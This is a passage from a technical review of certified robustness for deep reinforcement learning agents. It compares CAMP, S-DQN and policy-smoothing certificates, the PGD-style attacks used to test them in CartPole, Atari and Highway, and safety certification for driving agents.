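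This may explain why the choice of λ mattered little in CartPole. Wang and colleagues tried six values from 0.5 to 16, and the certified returns were mostly similar. They fell in a few cases where λ was small and the noise large, or the reverse.

A network also cannot have a wide gap everywhere. Its outputs change continuously with the observation, so the gap must fall to zero somewhere between an observation where "left" has the highest Q-value and one where "right" does. Training can at best move these zeros to observations the agent rarely encounters.

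In CartPole and Highway, the two networks took turns choosing actions in the same environment and stored their experience separately. Wang and colleagues found separate storage more stable than shared storage. In Atari, they trained the reference network first.

### Certified returns with CAMP

Wang and colleagues certified every agent with policy smoothing, using 10,000 games per agent. The table compares CAMP with Gaussian training and gives Atari noise and budgets on the 0–1 pixel scale.

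| Environment | Smoothing noise σ | Certified return with CAMP | Budgets with the clearest lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-1 | 0.2 to 1.0 | Higher at every σ | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Cartpole-5 | 0.2 to 1.0 | Higher at every σ, about double at σ = 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.8, and up to 1.0 at σ = 0.4 |
| Highway | 0.4 to 2.0 | Much higher at every σ | No range singled out |
| Pong, one round | 0.05 and 0.1 | Slightly higher | 0.04 to 0.25 |
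| Freeway | 0.05 and 0.1 | Slightly higher | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Bank Heist | 0.05 and 0.1 | Slightly higher | 0 to 0.3 |

The doubling in Cartpole-5 holds at budgets from 0.5σ to 2.5σ. A moderate improvement in noisy play could double the certified return at 2.5σ, but doubling it at 0.5σ takes a large improvement. For instance, to raise the certified probability of surviving to a given step from 0.31 to 0.62 at 0.5σ, the agent has to raise its survival probability without an attack from 0.50 to 0.79. CAMP must therefore have produced an agent that balances the pole much better under noise.

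During training without noise, CAMP reached the maximum CartPole return as fast as Gaussian training or slightly later. With more noise, it reached higher returns than Gaussian training, and sooner. Gaussian training already optimizes average return under noise, so CAMP's lead at small budgets suggests that Gaussian training did not find the best available policy.

In Atari, some of the gains occur at budgets too large for much return to be certified. At a budget of 0.4 in Freeway, which is 4σ for the noisier agent, sampling error alone limits the certified return to less than 4% of the highest score in the 10,000 games. If that score is 4 points, even an agent that scored 4 in every game could have a certified return of only about 0.15. This limit matters much less at the smaller Freeway budgets, or in Pong, where the budgets for σ = 0.1 run from about 0.4σ to 2.5σ.

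Differences between training runs could also explain a small lead. In their instructions for reproducing the CartPole results, Wang and colleagues warn that DQN training can be highly unstable and that agents trained on different graphics cards may vary in quality.

Wang and colleagues' Gaussian-trained agents gave different results from those Kumar and colleagues had published, possibly because the teams used different software libraries and because Kumar and colleagues fed the Atari networks pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1. The doubling in CartPole is therefore a gain over one implementation of Gaussian training, and the gain over another could be larger or smaller.

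CAMP agents also kept higher returns than Gaussian-trained agents in most of the attacks that Wang and colleagues ran.

### Noise-free returns and training cost

A training method that improves certificates could make agents perform worse in ordinary conditions. Wang and colleagues checked this by training agents without noise and averaging each agent's results over 100 games.

| Environment | Noise-free return, CAMP | Noise-free return, Gaussian | GPU hours, CAMP | GPU hours, Gaussian |
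|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-1 | 200.00 | 199.94 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Cartpole-5 | 195.81 | 199.50 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Highway | Not reported | Not reported | 13.78 | 7.00 |
| Pong, one round | 0.91 | 0.90 | 27.91 | 12.73 |
| Freeway | 4.00 | 4.00 | 29.75 | 14.60 |
| Bank Heist | Not reported | Not reported | 20.11 | 19.63 |

The returns are almost the same except in Cartpole-5, where CAMP lost about four steps per episode. The difference in Pong is one win in 100 rounds. Because these agents never trained with noise, their returns do not show how an agent trained for σ = 1 would perform without noise. That result would be more useful to someone who wants to switch smoothing on and off.

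CAMP took about twice as long to train in every environment except Bank Heist. In CartPole and Highway, a second network has to learn alongside the first. In Atari, the primary network added only 1 million training steps to the reference network's 10 million, so much of the extra time may have come from test games, which Wang and colleagues included in the training times. They tested the primary network with 100 games every 1,000 steps, for a total of 100,000 games, compared with about 10,000 for the reference network. However, the same schedule should have slowed training in Bank Heist too.

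### Removing the noise before the network sees it

S-DQN, which Wang and colleagues cite but do not compare with CAMP, puts a denoiser in front of an already trained Q-network. The denoiser is a second neural network that estimates the clean frame from a noisy one. Sun and colleagues train only the denoiser, using a loss with two parts.

The reconstruction loss is the average squared difference between the denoised frame and the true one, so on its own it weights every pixel equally. In Pong, the ball covers only a few of the 7,056 pixels in a frame, so a denoiser could erase the ball and barely increase the loss.

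The other part is the usual DQN error, which compares the Q-value of the denoised frame with a target computed from the clean next frame. If the denoiser erased the ball, the Q-values would change whenever the ball matters, and this loss would rise. The clean target also distinguishes S-DQN from the Gaussian training loss above, which has noise in both the Q-value and the target.

To choose an action, S-DQN makes several noisy copies of the frame, denoises each one and takes the action that the Q-network rates highest for the most copies. A few copies are enough for good play. In Pong, S-DQN scored 18.2 out of 21 with one copy, 20.4 with five and 21.0 with 100. Each step took 9 milliseconds with five copies and 115 milliseconds with 100.

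Training the denoiser took 300,000 frames and about 12 hours. On the same hardware, SA-DQN needed 40 hours and RADIAL 17. S-DQN also needs a trained Q-network to start from, so a full comparison should include that network's training time.

### The case against earlier smoothed agents

Sun and colleagues argue that smoothing makes earlier agents play too badly to be usable in practice. With σ = 0.1 and no attack, smoothed versions of SA-DQN, RADIAL and a related robust agent, WocaR-DQN, scored −21 in Pong, losing every point, and the smoothed ordinary DQN scored −20.8. Without smoothing, these agents scored between 20 and 21.

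In Freeway, all four smoothed agents averaged 22.2 points, compared with 30 to 34 without smoothing. The identical scores suggest that the agents took the same action at nearly every step, most likely "up". Three of them also had identical certified returns of 19 to 20, as one would expect from agents that no longer respond to the screen.

These results are strong evidence against smoothing an agent that never trained with noise, but not against Gaussian training, because none of the smoothed baselines in the S-DQN comparison was trained with noise. Sun and colleagues describe earlier methods, including policy smoothing, as adding noise only at test time, but Kumar and colleagues also trained their agents with noise.

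The closest test is a version of S-DQN without the denoiser. It scored −21 in Pong, 0 in Freeway and 960 in Road Runner, compared with 20.4, 34.0 and 47,480 for the full method. Sun and colleagues conclude that agents can hardly learn under this noise without a denoiser. But other researchers have trained DQNs directly on noisy frames in Pong and Freeway, and Wang and colleagues trained theirs for 10 million steps. If the version without a denoiser was trained on only 300,000 frames, it may have needed more training.

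### Certified results for S-DQN

With σ = 0.1, the certified radii for single actions of S-DQN built on a RADIAL network averaged 0.104 in Pong and 0.113 in Freeway. These are close to 0.116, the largest radius that voting with 100 noisy copies can certify at this σ, so more copies would probably give larger radii.

In the same comparison, LoAct's radii were zero for RADIAL and the ordinary DQN, and about 0.06 for SA-DQN in Pong and Freeway. However, Sun and colleagues used 100 copies for LoAct, whereas Wu and colleagues used 10,000. With 100 copies, LoAct cannot certify an action unless its lead exceeds about a quarter of the Q-value range. Sun and colleagues chose 100 because 10,000 copies per step is impractical. That is a fair objection to LoAct, but using so few copies makes the zeros a poor measure of the agents themselves.

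Sun and colleagues certified the returns of whole episodes with a percentile bound like the one in GRe. They used 1,000 games and a budget of ε at each of 2,500 steps, which gives a total budget of 50ε. The table shows the certified returns for ε = 0.002, a total budget of 0.1.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | Road Runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-DQN on a RADIAL network | 20 | 30 | 29,400 |
| S-DQN on an ordinary DQN | 17 | 30 | 25,097 |
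| S-DQN with adversarial training | 17 | 30 | 24,483 |
| SA-DQN, smoothed only in testing | −21 | 20 | 15,197 |
| RADIAL, smoothed only in testing | −21 | 20 | 5,497 |
| Ordinary DQN, smoothed only in testing | −21 | 12 | 100 |

The agents in this table act on one noisy copy per step, without a vote. The Pong results are for full games, which Kumar and colleagues could not usefully certify. With a total budget of 0.25, or 2.5σ, S-DQN on a RADIAL network had a certified score of 18. The certified median under an attack of this size is about the score that marks off the worst half a percent of unattacked games, and it stays high because this agent won nearly all of its games by a wide margin. However, the budget is too small to brighten every pixel of a single frame by one grey level.

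The Road Runner results at larger budgets need more evidence. If the bound is on the median, as in GRe, 1,000 games can support it only up to about 2.75σ. Road Runner's σ is 0.05, so the three largest budgets in the paper are 3σ, 4σ and 5σ, all above that limit. From 4σ to 5σ, the bound for S-DQN on an ordinary DQN falls only from 18,067 to 18,001, probably because it has already reached the lowest return in the sample, so the true guarantee at 5σ could be far lower.

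### S-DQN under attack

Attacks designed for ordinary agents can make a smoothed agent look safer than it is. Standard PGD searches for a perturbation that changes the network's output on the clean frame, but a smoothed agent acts on noisy copies of that frame. Sun and colleagues therefore add fresh noise at each step of the search. With changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, or 12.75 grey levels, their attack lowered the Freeway score of an S-DQN built on an ordinary DQN from 34.0 to 6.6, while standard PGD lowered it only to 32.0.

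All smoothed agents were tested with the new attack, and the others with standard PGD. The table shows returns averaged over Pong, Freeway and Road Runner, scaled so that 1 is the score of an ordinary DQN when it is not attacked.

| Agent | No attack | 0.01 per pixel | 0.03 per pixel | 0.05 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-DQN on a RADIAL network | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| S-DQN with adversarial training | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
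| S-DQN on an ordinary DQN | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| RADIAL | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| SA-DQN | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary DQN | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

RADIAL without smoothing did as well as any S-DQN agent against the weakest attack, but it fell far behind once the perturbations reached 0.03. At 0.05, it lost every point in Pong, and its remaining score of 0.21 came almost entirely from Freeway, where it scored about as much as the agents that seem to have ignored the screen.

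S-DQN scores higher under attack when the network behind its denoiser is itself robust. In Road Runner, under an attack of size 0.05, the version with an ordinary DQN scored 0 and the version with a RADIAL network scored 13,020, about a third of its score without an attack. Sun and colleagues also tested PA-AD, an attack in which a second agent learns to mislead the first. S-DQN with a RADIAL network scored 0.67 under this attack, 2.7 times the score of the best agent without smoothing.

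Each result is an average of only five episodes, so small differences mean little. The attacks are also much larger than anything the certificates cover. A change of 0.05 in every pixel of one frame has an l2 norm of 4.2, 17 times the largest budget that Sun and colleagues certified for a whole game.

The trade-off between noise and return remains even with the denoiser. For S-DQN on an ordinary DQN in Freeway, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.15 increased the score under the 0.05 attack from 6.6 to 20.2, but lowered the unattacked score from 34.0 to 26.4. In Road Runner, the same change cut the unattacked score from 39,200 to 16,860.

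### Adjusting the noise to the observation

CAMP and S-DQN both use the same σ for every observation in an episode. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) shows that in image classification no single σ works well at both small and large radii, because the best noise level differs widely between images. The method uses one smoothed network to choose σ for each image and another to classify the image at that σ.

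The guarantee holds as long as σ stays the same for every image within the certified radius. The network that chooses σ therefore needs a certificate too, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. If the choice of σ is certified up to 0.8 and the class up to 1.1, the result is valid up to 0.8. The error rates of the two certificates add up, so each must have a lower error rate to keep the overall confidence the same.

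On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the method certified 15.6% to 20% more images at radii from 0.5 to 1.0 than earlier methods with adjustable noise. It used about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing to classify an image.

An agent could use the same idea to certify single actions, since a DQN that chooses its action by a vote over noisy copies of the observation is a smoothed classifier with actions as its classes. In Pong, it could use more noise when the right move is obvious and less when it has to locate the ball precisely. Certifying the return this way would require a new proof, because the one by Kumar and colleagues assumes the same σ at every step. An adversary could also use part of its budget to make the agent choose an unsuitable noise level.

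## What attacks show in each environment

An attack measures how much return an agent loses to the perturbations that one search method finds. Most attacks on DQN agents use PGD, which changes an observation in small steps until the agent takes a worse action. The results depend on the environment, how much the attacker may change each observation, when it attacks, and whether the agent adds smoothing noise during the test.

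### How the attacker searches

Kumar and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use nearly the same attack. The attacker can read the network and follows this procedure at each step of an episode:

1. Pick a target action with a lower Q-value than the action the agent is about to take.
2. Compute which small change to the observation would most favour the target action, and move the observation a short distance in that direction.
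3. Repeat this until the agent would take the target action or the budget runs out.
4. Do the same for the other actions, then use the perturbation that causes the action with the lowest Q-value for the true observation.
5. Subtract the perturbation from the episode budget and carry the rest over to the next step.

The subtraction uses squares, so a perturbation of 0.12 from a budget of 0.2 leaves √(0.2² − 0.12²) = 0.16.

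PGD moves the observation by 0.01 at a time in both papers. Wang and colleagues also ran AutoPGD (APGD), which halves its step size during the search, so it can stop closer to the point where the agent's action changes and use less of the budget. They left out APGD's usual random starting point because it used up the budget too quickly.

APGD's first step was 5% of the total budget in most environments but 50% in Bank Heist. The squares of the perturbation sizes add up to at most the square of the budget, so an attacker can make 400 perturbations at 5% of the budget but only four at 50%. Unless halving the step size helped a great deal, APGD could perturb only a few observations in Bank Heist. PGD did not have this problem, since its step was at most 1/35 of the largest Atari budget.

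### Spending the budget too early

An attacker that starts perturbing observations at the first step may use up its budget before the point where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose the budget in Pong is 0.2. While the ball is far away, all moves have similar Q-values, and a perturbation of 0.05 is enough to change the agent's action. When the ball arrives, changing the action requires a perturbation of 0.1. An attacker that changes every action it can runs out of budget after 16 steps, probably before the ball reaches the paddle. An attacker that waits could use the same budget to cause four wrong moves just as the ball arrives.

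Kumar and colleagues' attacker acts only when the target action's Q-value is below the best action's by at least a set threshold. They tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in one-round Pong and 4, 6, 8 and 10 in five-frame CartPole, and reported the most harmful one for each budget. Wang and colleagues' attack also has a threshold setting, but the result files in their CartPole instructions are labelled "threshold=0", and Wang and colleagues confirm that their attacks start using the budget at the first step. The returns they measured could therefore be well above the worst case.

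An attacker that applies a threshold to each step separately still misses harm that builds up through many small errors. Finding the worst attack would require planning over the whole episode.

The attacker also uses the agent's own Q-values to judge which action would do the most harm. In an ordinary DQN, these values estimate the return, but CAMP's primary network learns only to match the reference network's actions and widen the Q-gap. This makes no difference in CartPole, where there is only one other action. In Highway and Bank Heist, which have 4 and 18 actions, the attacker might pick a less harmful action against a CAMP agent than against a Gaussian-trained one, which would make CAMP look more robust than it is.

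Zhang and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with agents that learn a policy directly instead of Q-values. One defended agent had a return of 3,704 without an attack and 3,698 under an attack guided by the value network from its own training. An attack that first learned a separate value function cut the return to 1,236. A simple check for CAMP could choose target actions with the reference network's Q-values, which do estimate returns.

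### Whether the attacked agent adds noise

A policy-smoothing certificate covers an agent that adds fresh noise to every observation, so an attack can test the certificate only if the agent adds that noise during the attack. Kumar and colleagues kept the noise when they attacked their smoothed agents. In the attack algorithm that Wang and colleagues print, the agent acts on the perturbed observation without adding noise. If their experiments followed that algorithm, they attacked agents that had trained with noise but no longer used it.

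An agent can behave very differently with and without smoothing noise. Suppose the network gives "right" the highest value almost everywhere near the true observation, but gives "left" the highest value in a tiny region 0.1 away. The noisy observation rarely falls in that region, so the smoothed agent nearly always goes right, even if an attacker shifts its observation by 0.1. Without noise, the attacker can move the observation into the region and make the agent go left every time.

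Wang and colleagues describe their certified returns as lower bounds on the returns they measured under attack. That is true only if the attacked agents added noise. Otherwise, the measured returns neither confirm nor contradict the certified ones.

Turning the noise off can also lower the return of an agent trained with it. In Atari with σ = 25.5, the noise typically moves a training frame by an l2 distance of more than 2,000 grey levels, so a clean frame looks unlike anything the agent saw in training. Some of the return such an agent loses in the test could come from this mismatch rather than from the attack.

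### CartPole and Highway

Wang and colleagues averaged results over 1,000 episodes for each combination of agent, attack and budget. The table gives their settings, with Atari values on the 0–1 pixel scale.

| Environment | Training noise σ | Episode budget τ | Largest τ relative to σ | Largest τ spread evenly over the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0, 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.0 | 5σ and 1.7σ | 0.07 per step, or 4 degrees of pole angle |
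| Highway | 0, 0.8 and 1.6 | 0.4 to 2.0 | 2.5σ and 1.25σ | 0.37 per step |
| Atari | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.35 | 7σ and 3.5σ | 0.02 per frame, or a fifteenth of a grey level per pixel |

In CartPole, CAMP agents trained with noise usually kept higher returns under attack than the matching Gaussian-trained agents. CAMP also did better against large perturbations when neither agent had trained with noise. These two agents both scored about 200 in Cartpole-1 without an attack, so CAMP's advantage there cannot come from better play under noise. The wider Q-gap probably helped. A policy-smoothing certificate would not reflect that benefit.

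The wider gap does not protect every step. Wang and colleagues recorded each CartPole agent's smallest Q-gap over 10,000 games. It was zero for Gaussian-trained agents and never more than about 0.0002 for CAMP agents. They take the difference as evidence that CAMP is more robust, but almost any perturbation in the right direction would close a gap that small. CAMP's advantage under attack more likely comes from its gaps at typical steps.

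Kumar and colleagues found that an undefended CartPole agent was much more vulnerable when it saw five frames instead of one. They suggest this is because the network is more complex with 20 input numbers than with four. Another possible reason is that each altered frame stays in the agent's input for five steps, so one perturbation can affect five decisions.

CAMP and Gaussian-trained agents differed most in Highway. All the Gaussian-trained agents lost much of their return at every budget tested, starting at τ = 0.4. Neither attack affected the CAMP agents trained with noise. Even a CAMP agent trained without noise did better than its Gaussian counterpart at budgets of 0.8 or more under PGD and above 1.2 under APGD.

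Wang and colleagues list noise levels of 0, 0.8 and 1.6 in their set-up for this test, but they refer to CAMP agents trained with 0.2 and 0.6 when discussing the results. The latter are probably a slip, since they are the levels from the CartPole test and do not appear among the Highway certificates. The discrepancy affects how impressive the result is, because the largest budget is 2.5 times the noise if σ is 0.8 but ten times the noise if σ is 0.2.

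The Highway results also offer a way to check whether the agents were adding smoothing noise under attack. For an agent with σ = 1.6, an attack budget of 0.4 is a quarter of σ, so the policy smoothing formula limits the loss in average return to about a tenth of the possible range, or roughly 3 points out of 30. If the Gaussian-trained agent lost clearly more than that, it cannot have been adding the noise. Wang and colleagues describe the loss as significant, but they plot the returns without listing the values.

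### Atari games

Under attack, CAMP and Gaussian-trained agents both lost less return in Atari than in CartPole or Highway, and training with more noise made both more robust. With 1,000 rounds of Pong, a win rate near 90% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so smaller differences between CAMP and Gaussian training could be chance.

The two methods differed most clearly in Bank Heist, where the Gaussian-trained agents' return dropped quickly as the attack budget grew, while CAMP agents kept more of theirs. Bank Heist has the most actions, which gives an attacker more ways to do harm. However, it is also where the attacker depends most on CAMP's Q-values to choose a target, and where APGD took its very large first steps. An attack with smaller steps and better guidance could narrow the difference.

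### Are Atari agents inherently more robust?

Wang and colleagues conclude that Atari agents are "inherently more robust" against attacks, but the noise levels they list for the Atari attacks do not include zero, so all of those agents had trained with noise. Testing whether the robustness is inherent would require attacking agents without any defence.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues attacked undefended Atari agents by changing each pixel of every frame by up to one grey level, an l∞ norm of at most 1/255. They used ten steps of PGD. The table shows returns before and after the attack, averaged over 50 episodes.

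| Agent | Pong | Freeway | Bank Heist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21.0 → −21.0 | 34.0 → 0.0 | 1,308 → 56 |
| DQN with attacks on half of its training frames | 10.1 → −21.0 | 25.4 → 0.0 | 1,126 → 9 |
| Imitation learning, four-step attack | 19.7 → 18.1 | 32.9 → 32.5 | 239 → 191 |
| SA-DQN with PGD | 21.0 → 21.0 | 33.9 → 23.7 | 1,245 → 1,006 |

The ordinary DQN lost every point in Pong and failed to score in Freeway. Training on attacked frames did not help, and lowered returns in all three games when there was no attack. The imitation-learning agent from earlier work learned to copy a DQN's actions with a defence designed for classifiers. Its returns fell little under attack, but it faced a weaker attack and played Bank Heist badly even without one. In the four games tested, increasing the attack from 10 to 50 steps did not further lower the returns of SA-DQN trained with bounds.

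In 2024 tests by Sun and colleagues, changes of up to 0.01 per pixel reduced an ordinary DQN's average scaled score to zero.

These attacks look faint but are far larger than the ones in the CAMP paper. The largest budget Wang and colleagues allowed there, 0.35 for a whole episode, was enough to change every pixel by one grey level in only one frame. The attacker in the SA-DQN tests could make that change in every frame, which takes about 15 times that budget over 250 frames.

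A budget of 0.35 lets an attacker change about 8,000 pixels by one grey level over an entire episode, or 32 pixels per frame. The attacker in the SA-DQN tests could change about 1.8 million pixels over the same number of frames, so an agent could easily withstand the first attack and collapse under the second.

Even a small budget can be enough for an attack to succeed against an undefended agent. In one-round Pong, the attack by Kumar and colleagues reduced such an agent's return below the return certified for smoothed agents. That certified return is close to zero once the budget exceeds a few times σ, so the attack must have succeeded with a smaller budget. This suggests that the Atari agents in the CAMP paper owed much of their robustness to training with noise.

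Atari agents are more fragile than CartPole agents when attacks are compared by how much they change the observation, although the comparison depends on the measure used. The CartPole attack by Everett and colleagues almost halved an ordinary DQN's return, but it could shift the observed pole angle by about 4 degrees at every step, which is a large error for a balancing task. In Atari, changes of one grey level per pixel ruined an ordinary DQN's performance.

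The opposite holds if one measures budgets relative to the training noise, σ. The largest Atari budget was 7σ for the agents trained with less noise, compared with 5σ in CartPole, and the Atari agents still lost less. But robustness relative to σ is weak evidence of which task is harder to disrupt, because the same noise affects the two environments differently. Noise of σ = 0.2 can hide which way the pole leans in CartPole, while an Atari network can average over many noisy pixels to find an object.

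### The gap between attacks and certificates

At large budgets, smoothed agents are almost bound to keep more return under attack than their certificates guarantee. A Pong agent that wins 90% of its noisy rounds has a guaranteed win probability of only about 1% at 3.5σ, and practically zero at 7σ. Any agent that wins some rounds under attack will far exceed those figures, whether the attack is strong or weak. Attacks are more useful for judging certificates at budgets up to about 2σ, where the guarantee is substantial.

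Policy-smoothed agents are also hard to attack well. To attack them, Kumar and colleagues average the Q-values over 128 noisy copies of the observation and look for a perturbation that gives a worse action the highest average. The agent, however, acts on a single noisy copy that the attacker cannot predict. Suppose the attacker moves the observation just far enough for "left" to overtake "right" on average, then stops to save budget. On a single copy, the agent may still go right about half the time, so the attacker often uses budget without causing a mistake. A larger perturbation would make the mistake more likely but use more of the budget.

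The attacks by Wu and colleagues, which often matched LoRe's lower bound exactly, had an easier task. Their agent acts on an average over thousands of noisy copies, so its action changes as soon as the average does. Their attacker also gets a fresh budget ε at every step, so it doesn't have to choose which steps to attack.

Exact agreement is also more likely when returns are small whole numbers. If LoRe certifies one point in Freeway and the attacked agent scores one point, the bound is exact for that starting position and budget. In the ten-step CartPole tests, the bound and the attacked return could differ only slightly, so their agreement does not show how tight LoRe's bound would be over a full 200-step episode.

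## What has been certified for driving agents

Highway is the closest to a practical use among the environments in which CROP and CAMP certify agents. CAMP certifies returns there with policy smoothing, and CROP certifies both single actions and returns. A policy-smoothing certificate in Highway bounds the average return over many noisy drives, for perturbations that total at most τ per drive. A full drive has 30 decisions, one per second.

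### From normalized numbers to metres

According to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.common.observation*, an agent by default receives a table of 25 numbers, with one row for its own car and one for each of four nearby cars. Each row contains the car's position along and across the road, its speed in those two directions, and a flag that is 1 if the row describes a real car. The other cars' positions and speeds are relative to the agent's own.

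The simulator scales these numbers to between −1 and 1 by dividing positions along the road by 200 metres, positions across a three-lane road by 12 metres, and speeds by 80 metres per second. The smallest perturbation budget in the Highway attacks by Wang and colleagues is 0.4, which can shift a car's observed position by 80 metres along the road or 4.8 metres across it, or change its observed speed by 32 metres per second (115 km/h). The simulator's cars are 5 metres long and 2 metres wide, according to the Farama Foundation, so 80 metres is 16 car lengths.

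The errors are much smaller if the adversary spreads the same budget over a whole drive.

| Use of a budget of 0.4 | Error along the road | Error across the road | Error in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number at one decision | 80 m | 4.8 m | 32 m/s |
| One number at all 30 decisions | 15 m | 0.9 m | 5.8 m/s |
| All 25 numbers at all 30 decisions | 2.9 m | 0.18 m | 1.2 m/s |

In the first two rows, the adversary introduces only one of the three errors. In the last row, it introduces all three at once, for every car. The errors in the last row are the most like ordinary sensor noise, although almost 3 metres along the road is still a large error for a working range sensor. An error of 80 metres looks more like a software fault, such as confusing one car with another.

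Sensors can also miss a car. Suppose there are cars 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 metres ahead, all in the agent's lane and driving at the same speed. The table lists the nearest four. If the sensor misses the first car, the others move up a row, and every row shows a car 30 metres farther away. Four numbers change by 0.15 each, so the change has an l2 norm of 0.3. A budget of 0.4 covers this mistake at one decision, but ten of them in a drive would need a budget of 0.95.

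These conversions assume the default settings, because Wang and colleagues do not state which ones they used. They list four actions where the simulator normally has five, so they may have changed other settings too. With the ranges in an example on the Farama Foundation's *Observations* page, a perturbation of 0.4 would mean 40 metres or 8 metres per second. A certificate for a driving agent is therefore hard to interpret without the scaling.

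The smoothing noise is at least as large as these perturbations. In the Highway certificates, σ ranged from 0.4 to 2.0, which is 80 to 400 metres along the road under the default scaling. Neighbouring lanes are 4 metres apart, or 0.33 after scaling, so even the smallest σ can hide which lane another car is in. An agent that gets a high return under so much noise may have learned a way of driving that needs little information about traffic, such as going slowly and staying in its lane.

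An agent that ignored its observations and always drove slowly would earn between 20 and 22 points out of 30, depending on its lane, if it never crashed. No attack on its observations could lower that return, so a certified return of about 20 is weak evidence that an agent can respond safely to traffic it observes poorly.

### Returns and collisions

Two agents with the same return can have very different safety records. Under the default reward, a slow car in the left lane earns 20 points in a full drive without a crash. A fast car in the right lane earns one point per decision, so if it crashes at the 21st decision, which earns only a third of a point, it finishes with 20⅓ points. An agent that crashes this way in every drive therefore has a slightly higher return than the slow one.

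A certified return has to be extremely high to rule out a crash. A fast car that crashes at the last of 30 decisions earns 29.3 points, while an agent that never crashes earns at least 20. An average return between 20 and 29.3 could therefore come from an agent that never crashes or from one that crashes in every episode.

Policy smoothing can bound the collision rate instead, without a new proof or new training. The certifier only has to score each drive 1 if it ends without a crash and 0 otherwise, much like a round of Pong. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 noisy drives without a crash. At 95% confidence, its crash rate under noise is then at most 0.03%, and an attack of τ = σ can raise it to at most 0.75%. For 30-second drives, that limit is about one crash per hour of driving. If the agent crashes in 1% of its noisy drives, the limit under the same attack rises to about 9%, even before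 correcting for sampling error.

An hour between crashes is far too short for a real car, but this figure is easier to judge than a certified return. It could come from the same test drives if the certifier also recorded crashes.

### Certifying that the car stays out of danger

In *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022) certify safety rather than return. (This Wu is not the lead author of CROP.) They argue that attacks are rare, and that avoiding a crash during one matters much more than driving efficiently. If the perturbation at every step is smaller than the certified size, the car cannot enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of decisions. A state is unsafe if the car has collided or is within one unit of distance of another vehicle.

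Their agent works from images and consists of two networks. A perception network estimates the positions of the other vehicles from the image, and a DQN chooses an action based on the estimated positions of the two nearest vehicles. During training, the simulator supplies the true positions as labels for the perception network. The agent always has access to its own position.

The certification algorithm, TASC, searches a tree of possible futures for a given perturbation size ε:

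1. It bounds how far a perturbation of up to ε can shift the estimated positions. For l∞ perturbations, it computes these bounds from the network's weights. For l2 perturbations, it uses the median estimate over many noisy copies of the image.
2. It bounds the DQN's Q-values over that range of positions and lists every action that might have the highest one.
3. It simulates each of these actions and repeats the first two steps for the resulting scene.
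4. If no branch reaches an unsafe state, it moves to the next larger ε. Otherwise it stops and certifies the previous one.

Suppose that no perturbation of up to ε = 1/255, or one grey level per pixel, can change any action. At 2/255, an adversary can make the car speed up at the third decision, but every resulting drive is still safe. At 3/255, it can make the car speed up twice and come too close to the vehicle ahead. TASC then certifies 2/255, while a certificate that requires every action to stay the same would certify only 1/255.

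TASC resembles CROP's LoRe, but it can stop searching once it finds one unsafe state, whereas LoRe has to find the lowest return. TASC's analysis is somewhat loose between the two networks because it takes the largest possible error in any estimated coordinate and allows that error in all of them at once, even though there may be no single altered image that produces this combination.

Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik tested three scenarios in a customized version of Highway: a three-lane road, a two-lane road with oncoming traffic, and a road with an exit. In all three, TASC explored less than 5% of the full tree when certifying 5 decisions, less than 0.01% for 10 and less than 0.001% for 15.

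The last two percentages are less impressive than they sound, because the researchers also limited every search to 500 nodes. With five actions, a tree of 10 decisions has about 10 million final branches, so the limit alone would keep the share below 0.01%. Few searches reached the limit, which is better evidence of efficiency.

They also compared five ways of training the agent. The adversarial versions used perturbations of 1 to 3 grey levels per pixel. They present the results as charts.

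| Training | Certified safety | Reward without attack |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | Little or none | Reliably high |
| Training on attacked images | Little or none | Often lower |
| RADIAL, applied to both networks as one | Good in some scenarios, poor in others | Varied |
| Bounds applied to each network separately | Good in some scenarios, poor in others | Varied |
| RADIAL plus bounds on the perception network | Consistently good | Consistently good |

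The fourth method estimated the other vehicles' positions most accurately, but its safety results were uneven. This suggests that accurate position estimates are not enough for safety, since a small error at the wrong moment can still change the agent's action.

These certificates directly rule out crashes, which a bound on the return cannot do, but only under narrow conditions. Each one covers a single known starting scene and at most 15 decisions, so it does not rule out a later crash. The search also needs a simulator that predicts exactly how the scene will develop. The other vehicles in the three-lane scenario drive at constant speed, but real drivers brake and change lanes, which would add many more branches to the search tree.

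### Images and lidar

The certified returns in CROP and CAMP come from Highway agents that read the table of positions and speeds. The image-based agents of Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik have certified safety but no certified return. Highway's images are much simpler than those from a car's camera because the simulator draws the road from above, with no glare or rain and no vehicle hiding another. One example in the Farama Foundation's documentation uses grey images of 128 × 64 pixels.

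Policy smoothing could certify the return of an image-based driving agent without changing the proof, but the guarantee would cover only tiny perturbations. The sampling limit is the same as in Atari. With σ = 12.75 grey levels, 10,000 crash-free drives guarantee a 50% chance of a crash-free drive only up to a budget of about 44 grey levels in the l2 norm. Spread evenly over one two-million-pixel camera image, that budget would change each pixel by only 0.03 of a level. An agent might tolerate more noise in such a large image, which would allow a larger budget.

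Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can provide a much shorter observation. By default, Highway's simulated lidar divides the surroundings into 16 sectors and gives the distance to the nearest object and its relative speed for each. The Farama Foundation's code divides both values by 60, so a perturbation of 0.4 means 24 metres or 24 metres per second. A certificate for these 32 numbers would be easier to relate to real sensor errors than one for pixels. It would still assume that the processing before the network keeps errors within the certified size, which a proof about the driving agent cannot establish.

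### Smoothing in trajectory prediction

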